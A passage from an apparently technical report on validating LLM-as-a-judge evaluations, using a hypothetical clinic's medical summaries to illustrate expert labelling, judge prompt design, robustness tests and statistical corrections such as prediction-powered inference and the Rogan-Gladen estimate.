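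Guerdan and colleagues compared selecting a judge by forced choice with selecting one using response sets, on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. In the worst case, the judge selected by forced choice performed 31% worse than the one selected using response sets.

An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows how such a reversal can happen. It used a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity by forced choice, with five models from 2024 or earlier as judges. Nobody had asked the raters for response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues varied the assumed share of raters who had not called a comment toxic but would also have accepted "toxic". Choosing the judge by agreement with the majority always selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At shares of up to 20%, its decisions to keep or remove comments also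 matched people's decisions best. At 30%, it matched 55% of their decisions, while Mistral Small matched 84%. Even a 5% share doubled the estimated number of toxic comments. Because the true share is unknown, this case shows only that forced choice can select the wrong judge.

Guerdan and colleagues also simulated raters whose acceptable answers they knew. Collecting three ratings per output instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. When the form let raters express doubt, one rating worked as well as three forced choices. Even frequent rater slips affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did, because they count against every judge equally. The slips did distort the estimated share of toxic outputs, which corresponds to the clinic's pass rate. The simulated raters' opinions were drawn at random, though. Doctors applying narrow criteria would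 probably agree more often, so the benefit for the clinic may be smaller.

For a yes-or-no criterion, a third option, "either answer is defensible", records the same information as a response set. Graders could overuse it to avoid difficult decisions, so the form should ask for a reason, and the clinic should review any criterion on which it appears often, since the wording may need fixing. The form must also keep this option separate from "can't judge", because a doctor who sees two defensible answers has understood the case.

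### Combining the labels

The clinic eventually has to combine several experts' labels into a result, and the method it uses can affect whether a judge looks usable. For example, the healthcare judge usually agreed with at least one expert, but it agreed with the majority only about half the time.

A *majority vote* makes sense when the question has one right answer and the graders' mistakes are independent. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time:

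$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Voting doesn't help if all three experts misread the criterion in the same way, and it can do harm when only one of them notices a dangerous error. For example, if two doctors overlook "continue lisinopril" and the third notices it, the majority should not override the third doctor's judgement.

In *adjudication*, a further expert reads both labels, the graders' reasons and the transcript, preferably without seeing the graders' names, and decides on the label. This is defensible whenever evidence can settle the question, as it can for most disagreements caused by slips or gaps in expertise. It is much harder to defend when the graders differ in values, because the result is then just the adjudicator's preference.

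When several answers remain reasonable, the clinic can *keep the distribution*, for example by recording that seven of ten doctors would pass a summary. It can then test whether the judge is uncertain about the same summaries as the doctors. If it needs a pass-or-fail decision, it can set a threshold, which Guerdan and colleagues regard as a policy choice. For a dangerous fault, the clinic might fail a summary if at least three doctors in ten consider "fail" reasonable. Estimating a distribution takes many graders, because two passes out of three reveal little about what doctors in general would say.

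*Reporting by group* is right when experts disagree because they need different things from the text. Separate pass rates, such as 85% among treating doctors and 60% among colleagues who take over the patient, are more useful than their average. The clinic should define the groups before looking at the labels and have more than one or two graders in each. Otherwise it may mistake one doctor's habits for the needs of a group.

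The clinic can only afford two graders on 30 summaries, which rules out majority votes and detailed distributions. With five criteria, they produce 150 pairs of labels. Suppose they disagree on 18 and sort the causes as follows:

| Cause | Disagreements | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | 7 | Corrects the label after checking the transcript |
| Unclear criterion | 6 | Decides that "two tablets" isn't a dose, issues version 1.1 and rechecks that criterion |
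| Missing expertise | 2 | Asks a pharmacist |
| Different needs | 3 | Keeps both labels and refers the question to the owner |

The doctors should grade these 30 first, so that the clinician can use the clearer wording for the other 70. Nobody will check those 70 for slips. The 300 shared labels contained seven slips (about 2.3%), so her remaining 350 probably contain about eight more. If she fails only a few summaries on some criterion, one or two slips could noticeably change the judge's apparent accuracy on it. She should therefore recheck every failure on a mandatory criterion, and an equal number of passes, before anyone compares her labels with the judge's.

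## Building an automated judge and testing whether it follows the rubric

Once the clinician's labels have been checked, the clinic can build a judge and test how far to trust it. Ordinary code should handle every task that doesn't require understanding the text, such as counting words, checking for a medication heading and rejecting empty files, because it returns the same result every time and takes almost no compute.

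Checking criteria that depend on meaning requires a language model. A program that looks for a number followed by "mg" would reject "levothyroxine 50 micrograms" and accept the dose of the wrong drug. It also couldn't recognise a medication change in "let's swap that for something easier on your chest". But a model and a program can check a criterion together, with the model copying out each drug and dose and the program comparing them.

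The choice of model matters a great deal. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion that people had labelled as met or not met. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of met criteria the judge recognises and the share of unmet criteria it recognises. The invented judge that agreed with the clinician on 88 of 100 summaries recognised 84 of 90 passes but 4 of 10 failures, so its balanced accuracy is 67%.

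On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7%, about the same as human annotators (94.5%). Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On records of coding agents' work, which were about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 had the best score, 89.4%. Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that depended on taste or missing information, so a clinic's criteria may be harder to judge.

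### How to put a criterion to the judge

A judge can assess one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria in a call, all six models they tried lost accuracy on the coding records, often by ten points or more. On the shorter research reports, the changes were small and mixed. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls the underlying problem *rubric interference*, meaning that the verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the same call.

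Separate calls also cost less than one might expect, and the clinic can afford them for its five criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive 2026 models with separate and combined calls. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google models.

**Yes or no, or a scale.** Judges tend to use only part of a rating scale, so it may add less information to a yes-or-no judgment than it seems to. Their ratings also vary when they repeat the task. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models rate answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, with some randomness switched on. Across the ten repeats, the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%.

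The ratings also bunched near the top. Each prompt came with a better and a worse answer. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the better answer higher in 50.1% of cases, the same in about 42%, and lower in 7.4%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27%.

As a remedy, Girrbach and colleagues used the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible rating before it picks one:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k \cdot p(k)$$

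Suppose a judge gives one summary a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another an 80% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 7. Both would most often get an 8, but weighting each score by its probability gives 8.4 and 7.8. This method also gives the same score each time for the same inputs, because it doesn't sample a rating at random. The weighted scores matched or beat ordinary ratings at picking the preferred answer, with gains of up to five percentage points on average.

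Girrbach and colleagues also asked a model whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This worked well for choosing between answers but matched people's ratings less closely, because most probabilities were near 0 or 1. Where a model's probabilities were misleading, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity.

These models are now old, and they gave one overall rating, which is harder to define than a narrow criterion. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on single criteria. The ratings were usually more repeatable but not consistently more accurate. The clinic should stay with yes or no because its expert labels take that form. If its supplier provides probabilities, the clinic can use them to find borderline summaries.

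**Scoring one summary or comparing two.** Having the judge compare two summaries avoids many ties. But the judge may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and comparing every pair among 1,000 summaries would take 499,500 calls. Comparisons also give no pass rate, whether an expert or the judge makes them, so the clinic should score summaries one at a time and save comparisons for choosing between two systems.

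**Examples in the prompt.** Written criteria often omit conventions that human graders share. On a set of learners' essays, people put 36.3% of the ratings in the top two levels, while none of the three language models put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters were following such conventions. They didn't test whether examples would close the gap, but an example is an obvious way to show that "two tablets" is not a dose. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for building such judges, can add labelled examples to its standard prompt. Longer reference texts raise the problems of quality and style described earlier.

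**Quoted evidence.** The judge should quote the words that support its verdict so that a program can check that they appear in the text. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) combined a fixed rubric with quoted evidence and a statistical adjustment of the scores. Its scores stayed fairly stable when the rubric's wording or order changed, though the adjustment may account for much of that stability.

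Free-form explanations are riskier. Zhang and colleagues found that judges were most accurate in five of eight settings when they gave the verdict before the explanation, perhaps because a weak judge's mistaken explanation can lead it to a mistaken verdict if it comes first. However, they measured accuracy as agreement with a vote of three larger models, and both judges were small.

Some questions can't be answered from the transcript and summary alone. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether a dose matches current prescribing information, and finds uneven gains from judges that search for evidence. For the clinic, searching could even do harm. If the doctor prescribed an unusual dose and the summary reports it correctly, a judge that consults a drug guide might wrongly fail the summary. An unusual dose should instead trigger a separate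 alert to the doctor.

### Rubrics that physicians write for one case

The clinic applies the same five criteria to every visit, whereas HealthBench, a test of chatbots' medical answers that OpenAI released in May 2025, has separate criteria for each conversation. A judge decides whether a chatbot's answer meets each criterion. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench as a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries.

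*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this type of rubric with a patient whose blood pressure has not responded to a common class of drug. The criterion requires the answer to name a standard second-line class and give a correct starting dose. No general rubric could be so specific. But the criterion combines two requirements, so the judge needs instructions for scoring an answer that meets only one. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for checking rubrics, therefore checks whether each criterion measures a single behaviour.

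Like the clinic's nugget lists, such rubrics take expert time for every case, but a benchmark can reuse each one to test many chatbots.

Specific criteria do not guarantee that a judge will agree with human raters, either. On a sample of HealthBench verdicts, the three language models Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched the majority of physicians 70% to 80% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 79.6%. All three were their suppliers' cheaper models, and some of the mismatch probably reflects disagreement among the physicians themselves.

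### Tests for a new judge

The tests below change one thing at a time, so the clinic knows what should happen to the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) provides ready-made versions of several.

The first step is **repeated scoring**. In a small check by Rao and Callison-Burch, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items. Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority of three to five runs removed most of the random variation, but a majority can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. People also shouldn't ask the judge to reconsider only the verdicts they dislike, because judges can change their verdicts when challenged. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, nine leading models changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under fixed challenges.

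The repeat also provides a baseline for every other test. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering of a scale, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5, and converted the scores back. On a plain repeat, Gemma 4 31B matched its original scores for summaries 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 86.2%. With the numbering reversed, they matched 80.8% and 81.9% of the time. The reversal therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 points and GPT-5.4's by only about four, a difference that the reversed-scale results alone would not show.

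Norman and colleagues ran the swapped-order test on pairs of answers. If the judge sees one summary at a time, the clinic can instead swap the order of the permitted answers or the examples.

**Added length** shows whether a judge rewards padding. *BabelJudge* (2026), a set of such tests, repeats sentences at the end of a text. The repetition should not affect the verdict on the clinic's medication criterion, but it should change a pass on "states each fact only once" to a fail.

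**Planted omissions** are deletions made to a text so that the correct verdict is known in advance. *BabelJudge* removes names and final sentences, and also alters numbers. The clinic can delete a dose from a summary that passed and check that the judge now fails it.

In a **reversed criterion** test, the text stays the same and the requirement becomes its opposite. A judge that applies the criterion should reverse its verdict.

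### A judge that kept its verdict

Bagaria and colleagues ran this last test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the answers. A third, Mistral-7B, rewrote one criterion per conversation to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the rewrites. The judge, a small open model from 2024 called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

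Nearly all the other verdicts were "not met" under both wordings (82.4% for Gemma's answers and 64.7% for Llama's). The judge almost never returned "met" for both. It may have been biased toward "not met", but some of the criteria may also have been imperfect opposites. For example, "Advises seeing a doctor today" and "advises against seeing a doctor today" are both unmet if the answer doesn't mention doctors. Bagaria and colleagues don't report how often the criteria were imperfect opposites, so the figures may overstate how often the judge failed.

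A second experiment avoids most of this difficulty. It kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral write one answer that satisfied it and another that violated it. The judge told them apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 25% correct and 25% reversed, so this judge was only somewhat better than chance.

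Bagaria and colleagues conclude that model capacity is not the problem, but they tested no larger or newer judge. Related experiments suggest that capacity matters a lot. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had newer judges apply the same rule, worded positively and negatively, to Korean customer-service conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted itself in 3.5% of cases with Korean rubrics and in none with English ones. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, changed its verdict with the sentence structure in 24.3% of cases with Korean rubrics and 9.7% with English ones. Claude had drafted the test materials, which might have helped the Claude judges.

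Judges of images follow a similar pattern. When *NegT2IBench* (2026) asked whether something was present and then whether it was absent, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL correctly reversed its answer 77.5% of the time, and an older 7-billion-parameter model did so 40.7% of the time. Neither experiment repeats the HealthBench test, so the low figures describe one weak judge. A clinic that uses a leading model should expect far better results but still test for the fault.

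A judge that ignores its rubric is most dangerous when requirements change. Suppose the clinic starts to require that summaries give the reason for every medication change, and 420 of its 1,000 summaries don't. The judge passed 900 under the old rubric. If it ignores the new criterion, it will still pass about 900, although at most 580 meet the new rubric. The clinic would then wrongly conclude that the system writing the summaries needs no new instructions. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the clinician's earlier labels would not reveal the problem, because those labels reflect the old rubric.

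*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) switched safety judges from a strict policy to a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all in the right direction. But moving an exception to a different place in the policy, without changing its meaning, also changed verdicts by 6 to 9 percentage points. So when a rubric changes, some of the change in scores may come from the wording alone. The clinic should test each new criterion on summaries whose correct verdicts it knows under both the old and new requirements.

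### Repairing the prompt for the medication criterion

The clinic tests its first prompt on the 60 summaries that the clinician read while writing the rubric. (All the results here are invented.) Of these visits, 36 include a medication change. The prompt gives the judge the transcript and summary, followed by:

> Criterion: If the doctor changed a medication, the summary gives its name, dose and frequency. Is this criterion met? Answer "met" or "not met" and explain.

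The judge fails the omission test. When the clinic deletes one dose from each of 20 summaries that had passed, the judge still passes nine. Its explanations show two faults. In six cases, it found the dose in the transcript and treated it as part of the summary. In the other three, the summary mentions two drugs, and the judge stopped checking after finding full details for one. Peng and colleagues also found the second fault, which they call partial satisfaction, in leading models.

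The judge also fails four summaries that the clinician passed. Each says that the doctor stopped a drug but doesn't give its frequency, like "Stop lisinopril 10 mg" in summary A. The judge followed the rubric as written, but the rubric shouldn't require a frequency for a stopped drug. Changing only the prompt would leave the judge and the rubric with different rules, so the requirement owner issues version 1.2 of the rubric, which requires only the name of a stopped drug. The clinician had already graded that way, so her labels stay the same.

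The repaired prompt separates the transcript from the summary:

> Criterion: The summary gives the name, dose and frequency of every medication that the doctor started or altered, and the name of every medication that the doctor stopped.
>
> 1. From the transcript, list every medication that the doctor started, altered or stopped. Quote the words that show the change. If there are no such medications, answer "not applicable".
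> 2. Using only the summary, quote the name, dose and frequency of each medication on your list. Write "missing" for any detail the summary omits. A number of tablets is not a dose.
> 3. Check every medication on the list against the criterion. Then answer "met" or "not met".
>
> Example: the doctor starts losartan 50 mg once daily, and the summary says "start losartan once daily". The dose is missing, so the answer is "not met".

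A program checks that every quotation appears in the right text. For the reversed test, the clinic replaces the criterion with "The summary omits at least one of the required details", lists those details, and removes the example. For visits with a medication change, the new criterion is the exact opposite of the original.

| Test | Correct result | First prompt | Repaired prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
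| Score the summary again | Same verdict | 33 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Swap "met" and "not met" in the instructions | Same verdict | 32 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Repeat two sentences at the end | Same verdict | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Delete one dose | "Not met" | 11 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Reverse the criterion | Opposite verdict | 25 of 36 | 34 of 36 |

The repaired prompt is clearly better, but the test covered only 20 deletions. The judge succeeded on 19, so its true success rate on such deletions could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. Real omissions may also be harder to spot than a neatly deleted dose.

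### Keeping some labels out of sight

The clinic wrote the repaired prompt after studying the judge's mistakes on these 60 summaries, so its results on them probably overstate how well it would do on new ones. Picking the best of several prompts by their results on the same summaries has the same effect. Suppose ten prompts would each give the right verdict on 85% of all summaries. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would get about 92% of the 60 right, and the clinic would wrongly believe it had found an improvement.

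Rao and Callison-Burch measured this effect when they combined a cheap judge with a more expensive one. They used the cheap judge's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold and the expensive judge's verdict otherwise. On one set of chatbot answers, the combination was 0.6 points more accurate than the best single judge when they chose and tested the threshold on the same items. When they chose the threshold on half of the items and tested it on the other half, the combination was 0.9 points less accurate.

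The clinic should use the 60 summaries for tuning, including any examples in the prompt, and the 100 randomly drawn summaries for validation. It should then freeze the prompt, model and settings, run the judge once on the 100, and publish the four counts for each criterion. If someone rewrites the prompt after reading the errors, those 100 become tuning data, and the next version needs fresh labels. Statistically correcting for the judge's errors also requires labels that weren't used in tuning.

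Agreement among three models is not a substitute for the clinician's judgment, even though relying on it would save the clinician time. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) accept that several judges can increase confidence in a finding, but warn that this "does not prove that any one judge is valid".

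Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models repeated its wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. A vote among the models would nearly always have confirmed the mistake. Some of these apparent errors may come from doubtful human labels, but the models also repeated errors on items where all the human raters had agreed.

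On yes-or-no criteria, Peng and colleagues found that the judges' errors varied more. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records, which is a reason to use a second judge to find mistakes. If two models disagree about a summary, the clinician can look at it first. She should keep these summaries apart from the 100 random ones, because difficult cases would make both the judge and the summaries look worse than they are.

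## Combining a few expert judgements with many automated scores

The clinic has frozen the judge's prompt and run the judge on all 1,000 summaries, and the clinician has labelled 100 of them, drawn at random. From all this the clinic wants one number, the share of summaries that the clinician would pass if she had time to read every one. Suppose a summary passes if it meets both mandatory criteria, and the 100 labelled summaries come out like this (the figures are invented):

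| | Clinician: pass | Clinician: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 67 | 12 | 79 |
| Judge: fail | 4 | 17 | 21 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

Of the other 900 summaries, the judge passes 720, or 80%.

The clinician and the judge agree on 84% of the labelled summaries, and kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is about 0.58. The clinic could report the clinician's pass rate of 71%, but with 100 labels the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The judge's pass rate of 80% has a margin of less than three points, but it is probably too high, since the judge passed 79 of the labelled summaries and the clinician only 71. Having the judge score more summaries wouldn't help, because it would be just as lenient with them. Two corrections use the clinician's labels to remove the effect of this leniency.

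### Two corrections for one table

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the judge's average and subtracts the judge's average error. Among the 100 labelled summaries, the judge passed 12 that the clinician failed and failed 4 that she passed, so its pass count was too high by 8. Because the 100 are a random draw, the best guess is that the judge is equally lenient with the other 900:

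$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = 0.80 - \frac{12-4}{100} = 0.72$$

The method works without an explanation of why the judge makes errors, and it applies in the same way to ratings from 1 to 5 and to nugget recall.

The older correction comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. It uses two rates from the table. The judge passes 67 of the 71 summaries that the clinician passes, so its *sensitivity* $q_1$ is 0.944. It fails 17 of the 29 that she fails, so its *specificity* $q_0$ is 0.586. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, the judge's pass rate $p$ is made up of good summaries that it passes and bad ones that it lets through:

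$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.80+0.586-1}{0.586+0.944-1} = \frac{0.386}{0.530} \approx 0.73$$

The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the clinician's. Dividing by it also magnifies sampling errors in the numerator. Here $J$ is 0.53, so the errors nearly double, and the 95% interval for the clinic's pass rate runs from 60% to 86%. The clinician's labels alone give a narrower interval, 62% to 80%, so with this judge the clinic would do better to ignore the automated scores than to correct them with this formula.

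In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out when the Rogan-Gladen estimate beats expert labels alone. If a judge is equally good at recognising passes and failures, it must correctly identify at least 85% of each, even with unlimited automated scores. When the true pass rate is 71%, the minimum is 87%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came nearer. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

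Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for pass-or-fail labels PPI is the more precise of the two in large samples unless the judge is perfect. Their proof assumes that the labelled summaries are a random sample of all the summaries, as they are here.

The older Rogan-Gladen formula has one advantage when the labels come from a different batch. Suppose the clinic reuses these 100 labels for a new batch in June, and the judge passes 70% of the batch. PPI subtracts the same 8 points as before and gives 62%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 54%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, 54% is right, because a worse batch contains more bad summaries that the judge can wrongly pass, so it now overstates the pass rate by 16 points instead of 8. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true pass rate of the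 new batch was 50% and that of the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. But the clinic can't tell from the old labels whether the judge still makes the same errors, so fresh labels are safer if the expert can spare the time.

### How much weight the judge deserves

PPI as calculated above trusts the judge's scores fully before correcting them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic later added a weight, $\lambda$, on the judge, a step they call *power tuning*:

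$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{other}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the clinician's pass rate on the labelled summaries, and the two $\hat p$ are the judge's pass rates on the other 900 and on the labelled 100. With $\lambda = 0$ the judge's scores have no effect, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula is ordinary PPI. The bracket is the difference between the judge's two pass rates, which indicates whether the randomly drawn 100 are better or worse than the rest. The judge passed 79% of the labelled summaries and 80% of the others, so the estimate rises slightly above the clinician's 71%.

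How far it should move depends on how much the judge's verdict tells us about the clinician's. She passes 85% of the summaries that the judge passes (67 of 79) and 19% of those it fails (4 of 21). A pass from the judge instead of a fail is therefore worth about 0.66 of a pass from her. The best weight is this difference multiplied by the share of summaries without an expert label:

$$\lambda^* = 0.9 \times (0.848 - 0.190) \approx 0.59$$

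$$\hat\theta_{\lambda^*} = 0.71 + 0.59 \times (0.80-0.79) \approx 0.716$$

For the confidence interval, the clinic needs the squared correlation $r^2$ between the two sets of verdicts, which is 0.35 here. With $n = 100$ labels and $N = 1{,}000$ summaries in all, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar Y(1-\bar Y)}{n}\left(1-r^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.71\times0.29}{100}\,(1-0.35\times0.9)} \approx 0.038$$

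The 95% interval for the system's pass rate on visits of this kind runs from 64% to 79%, or 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The interval for these 1,000 summaries alone would be slightly narrower.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 77% to 83% |
| Clinician's labels alone | 71% | 62% to 80% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 73% | 60% to 86% |
| PPI, full weight | 72% | 64% to 80% |
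| PPI, tuned weight | 72% | 64% to 79% |

The judge's interval is by far the narrowest, and it doesn't even include the values that the corrected methods agree on.

Chen and colleagues showed that no standard method can beat tuned PPI on pass-or-fail labels in large samples. Other methods may do better on finer scales, because the clinician's average rating need not rise in a straight line with the judge's rating.

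They also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For three pairs of models, they kept 10% of the human votes (41 to 49) as labels and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. On several pairs, the interval from the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true result. The average width of a 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points for tuned PPI, 35 to 44 for full-weight PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

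Those figures favour tuned PPI over its rivals, but they don't show that using the judges helped. An ordinary interval calculated from the 41 to 49 votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide. Both judges were poor at this task, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. In theory, a well-chosen weight can't make the result less precise than the labels alone, but that guarantee holds only for large samples.

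### Why high agreement does not make raw scores safe

If a judge had a kappa of 0.85, the clinic might well skip the correction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated what happens then. The simulated outputs came from groups of equal quality, such as two equally good systems, and the judge had realistic faults, such as a preference for longer answers. The judge's raw scores were then compared between groups with a standard statistical test. Such a test should give a false positive in about 5% of cases.

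On rating scales, the share of false findings peaked when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as "almost perfect", and fell back to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This was true for several common measures of agreement, including a form of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily.

This is probably because agreement and bias are nearly separate. Agreement depends mostly on whether the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. A judge can do that very well and still give one system an extra fifth of a point for its longer answers. The test misses that extra fifth when the judge's scores are noisy, but finds a statistically significant difference when they are consistent.

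Pass-or-fail verdicts are less of a problem, because the risk of finding a false difference does fall as kappa rises. But even with a kappa of 0.81, Arawjo found false differences in about 37% of cases under strong bias. These rates depend on the faults built into the simulation, so they can't predict how often a particular judge would mislead the clinic. They do show that agreement short of near-perfect doesn't justify skipping the correction.

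A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement, even when its scores agree closely with human labels. In an example that Arawjo constructed, a student adds style rules to a program that writes feedback on practice job interviews, to make the feedback plainer. A judge scores both versions on 60 sessions, out of 25 points, and puts the plainer version 0.08 points behind. The student then labels a random 15 pieces of feedback from each version. The judge's agreement with those labels is high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But PPI with the same labels puts the plainer version 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

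The judge gave longer feedback higher scores, and the plainer feedback was shorter, so the bias almost exactly cancelled the true gain of 1.5 points that Arawjo had built into the data. With 15 labels per version, the correction changed the verdict in about 63% of 60 random repetitions, so the student could still miss the improvement.

Arawjo also tested the correction on 860 real essays, written on four topics by American students who were learning English. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics. Six small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025 scored the same essays, and their average agreed with the raters fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.66. But a standard test on the raw model scores found a difference between topics that would arise by chance about once in 5,000 times, mostly because the models scored essays on one topic too high. After correction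 with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant. Across 300 random selections of essays to label, the corrected test reported a difference 5% of the time, which is the expected rate of false positives.

That procedure used several judges, a random sample and two human raters per essay, which is more than most teams manage. But it left out the last step, which is to include the disagreements between judge and raters in the calculation.

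### What the judge saves

The correction makes the judge's scores usable, but the clinic still has to decide whether they are worth the effort. The formula for the standard error can answer this if we turn it into a number of labels. To reach the same precision without a judge, the clinician would have to label

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)} = \frac{100}{1-0.35\times0.9} \approx 146$$

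summaries. The judge has saved her 46 labels. If each takes ten minutes, that is almost eight hours of her time.

Automatically scoring a million summaries instead of 1,000 would make the 100 labels worth only about eight more labels. The judge's quality matters much more. At an $r^2$ of 0.6, the same 100 labels and 1,000 scores would be worth 217 labels, and at 0.8 they would be worth 357. The judge in the first table of this report, which agreed with the clinician on 88% of summaries but had an $r^2$ of 0.11, would have made 100 labels worth 111. A judge with the median correlation in the healthcare studies that Li, Li and colleagues reviewed, 0.69, would have made them worth about 175.

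Arawjo recommends an $r^2$ of at least 0.4. In the simulations, a judge of that quality made each label worth about 1.6 labels on average and never less than 1.36. Such a judge typically had a kappa of about 0.6. Below an $r^2$ of 0.2, the gain could shrink to almost nothing, and Arawjo advises against using the judge. The clinic's judge, at 0.35, falls between these two thresholds. It is worth using because it already exists, though building it for this batch alone might not have been worth the effort.

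These thresholds are rules of thumb, and the gain depends on how many labels a team starts with. With 30 labels, 300 automated scores and an $r^2$ of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of 17 labels, which a team could collect in an afternoon.

The clinic can also use the formula to plan how many labels to collect. If it wanted a margin of five points either way, it would need about 316 labels without a judge and about 232 with this one. The clinician can't label even 232, so the clinic has to accept a wider margin or find a second grader.

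Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 expert labels for each *condition* (each system or prompt under comparison) and advises aiming for 30. Arawjo's free Python package, evalstats, does not report corrected results below that minimum. It also draws the random sample for labelling, reports $r^2$ and applies the correction to averages, intervals and nine common statistical tests. In 717,600 simulated analyses, its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

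### Comparing two systems

Suppose the clinic is considering a new system. The best design is to have both systems summarise the same visits and to look at the difference on each visit. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted PPI to this design. If $D^Y$ is the difference between the expert's scores for the two outputs and $D^F$ the difference between the judge's scores, the estimate is

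$$\hat\delta = \overline{D^Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\overline{D^F}_{\text{other}} - \overline{D^F}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

It is the same formula as before, with differences in place of scores, and the best weight follows in the same way:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(D^Y, D^F)}{\left(1+\frac{L}{U}\right)\text{Var}(D^F)}$$

where $L$ is the number of labelled visits and $U$ the number of others. The two kinds of score don't even need the same scale. Expert marks out of 100 and judge scores between 0 and 1 work together, because $\lambda$ converts one into the other.

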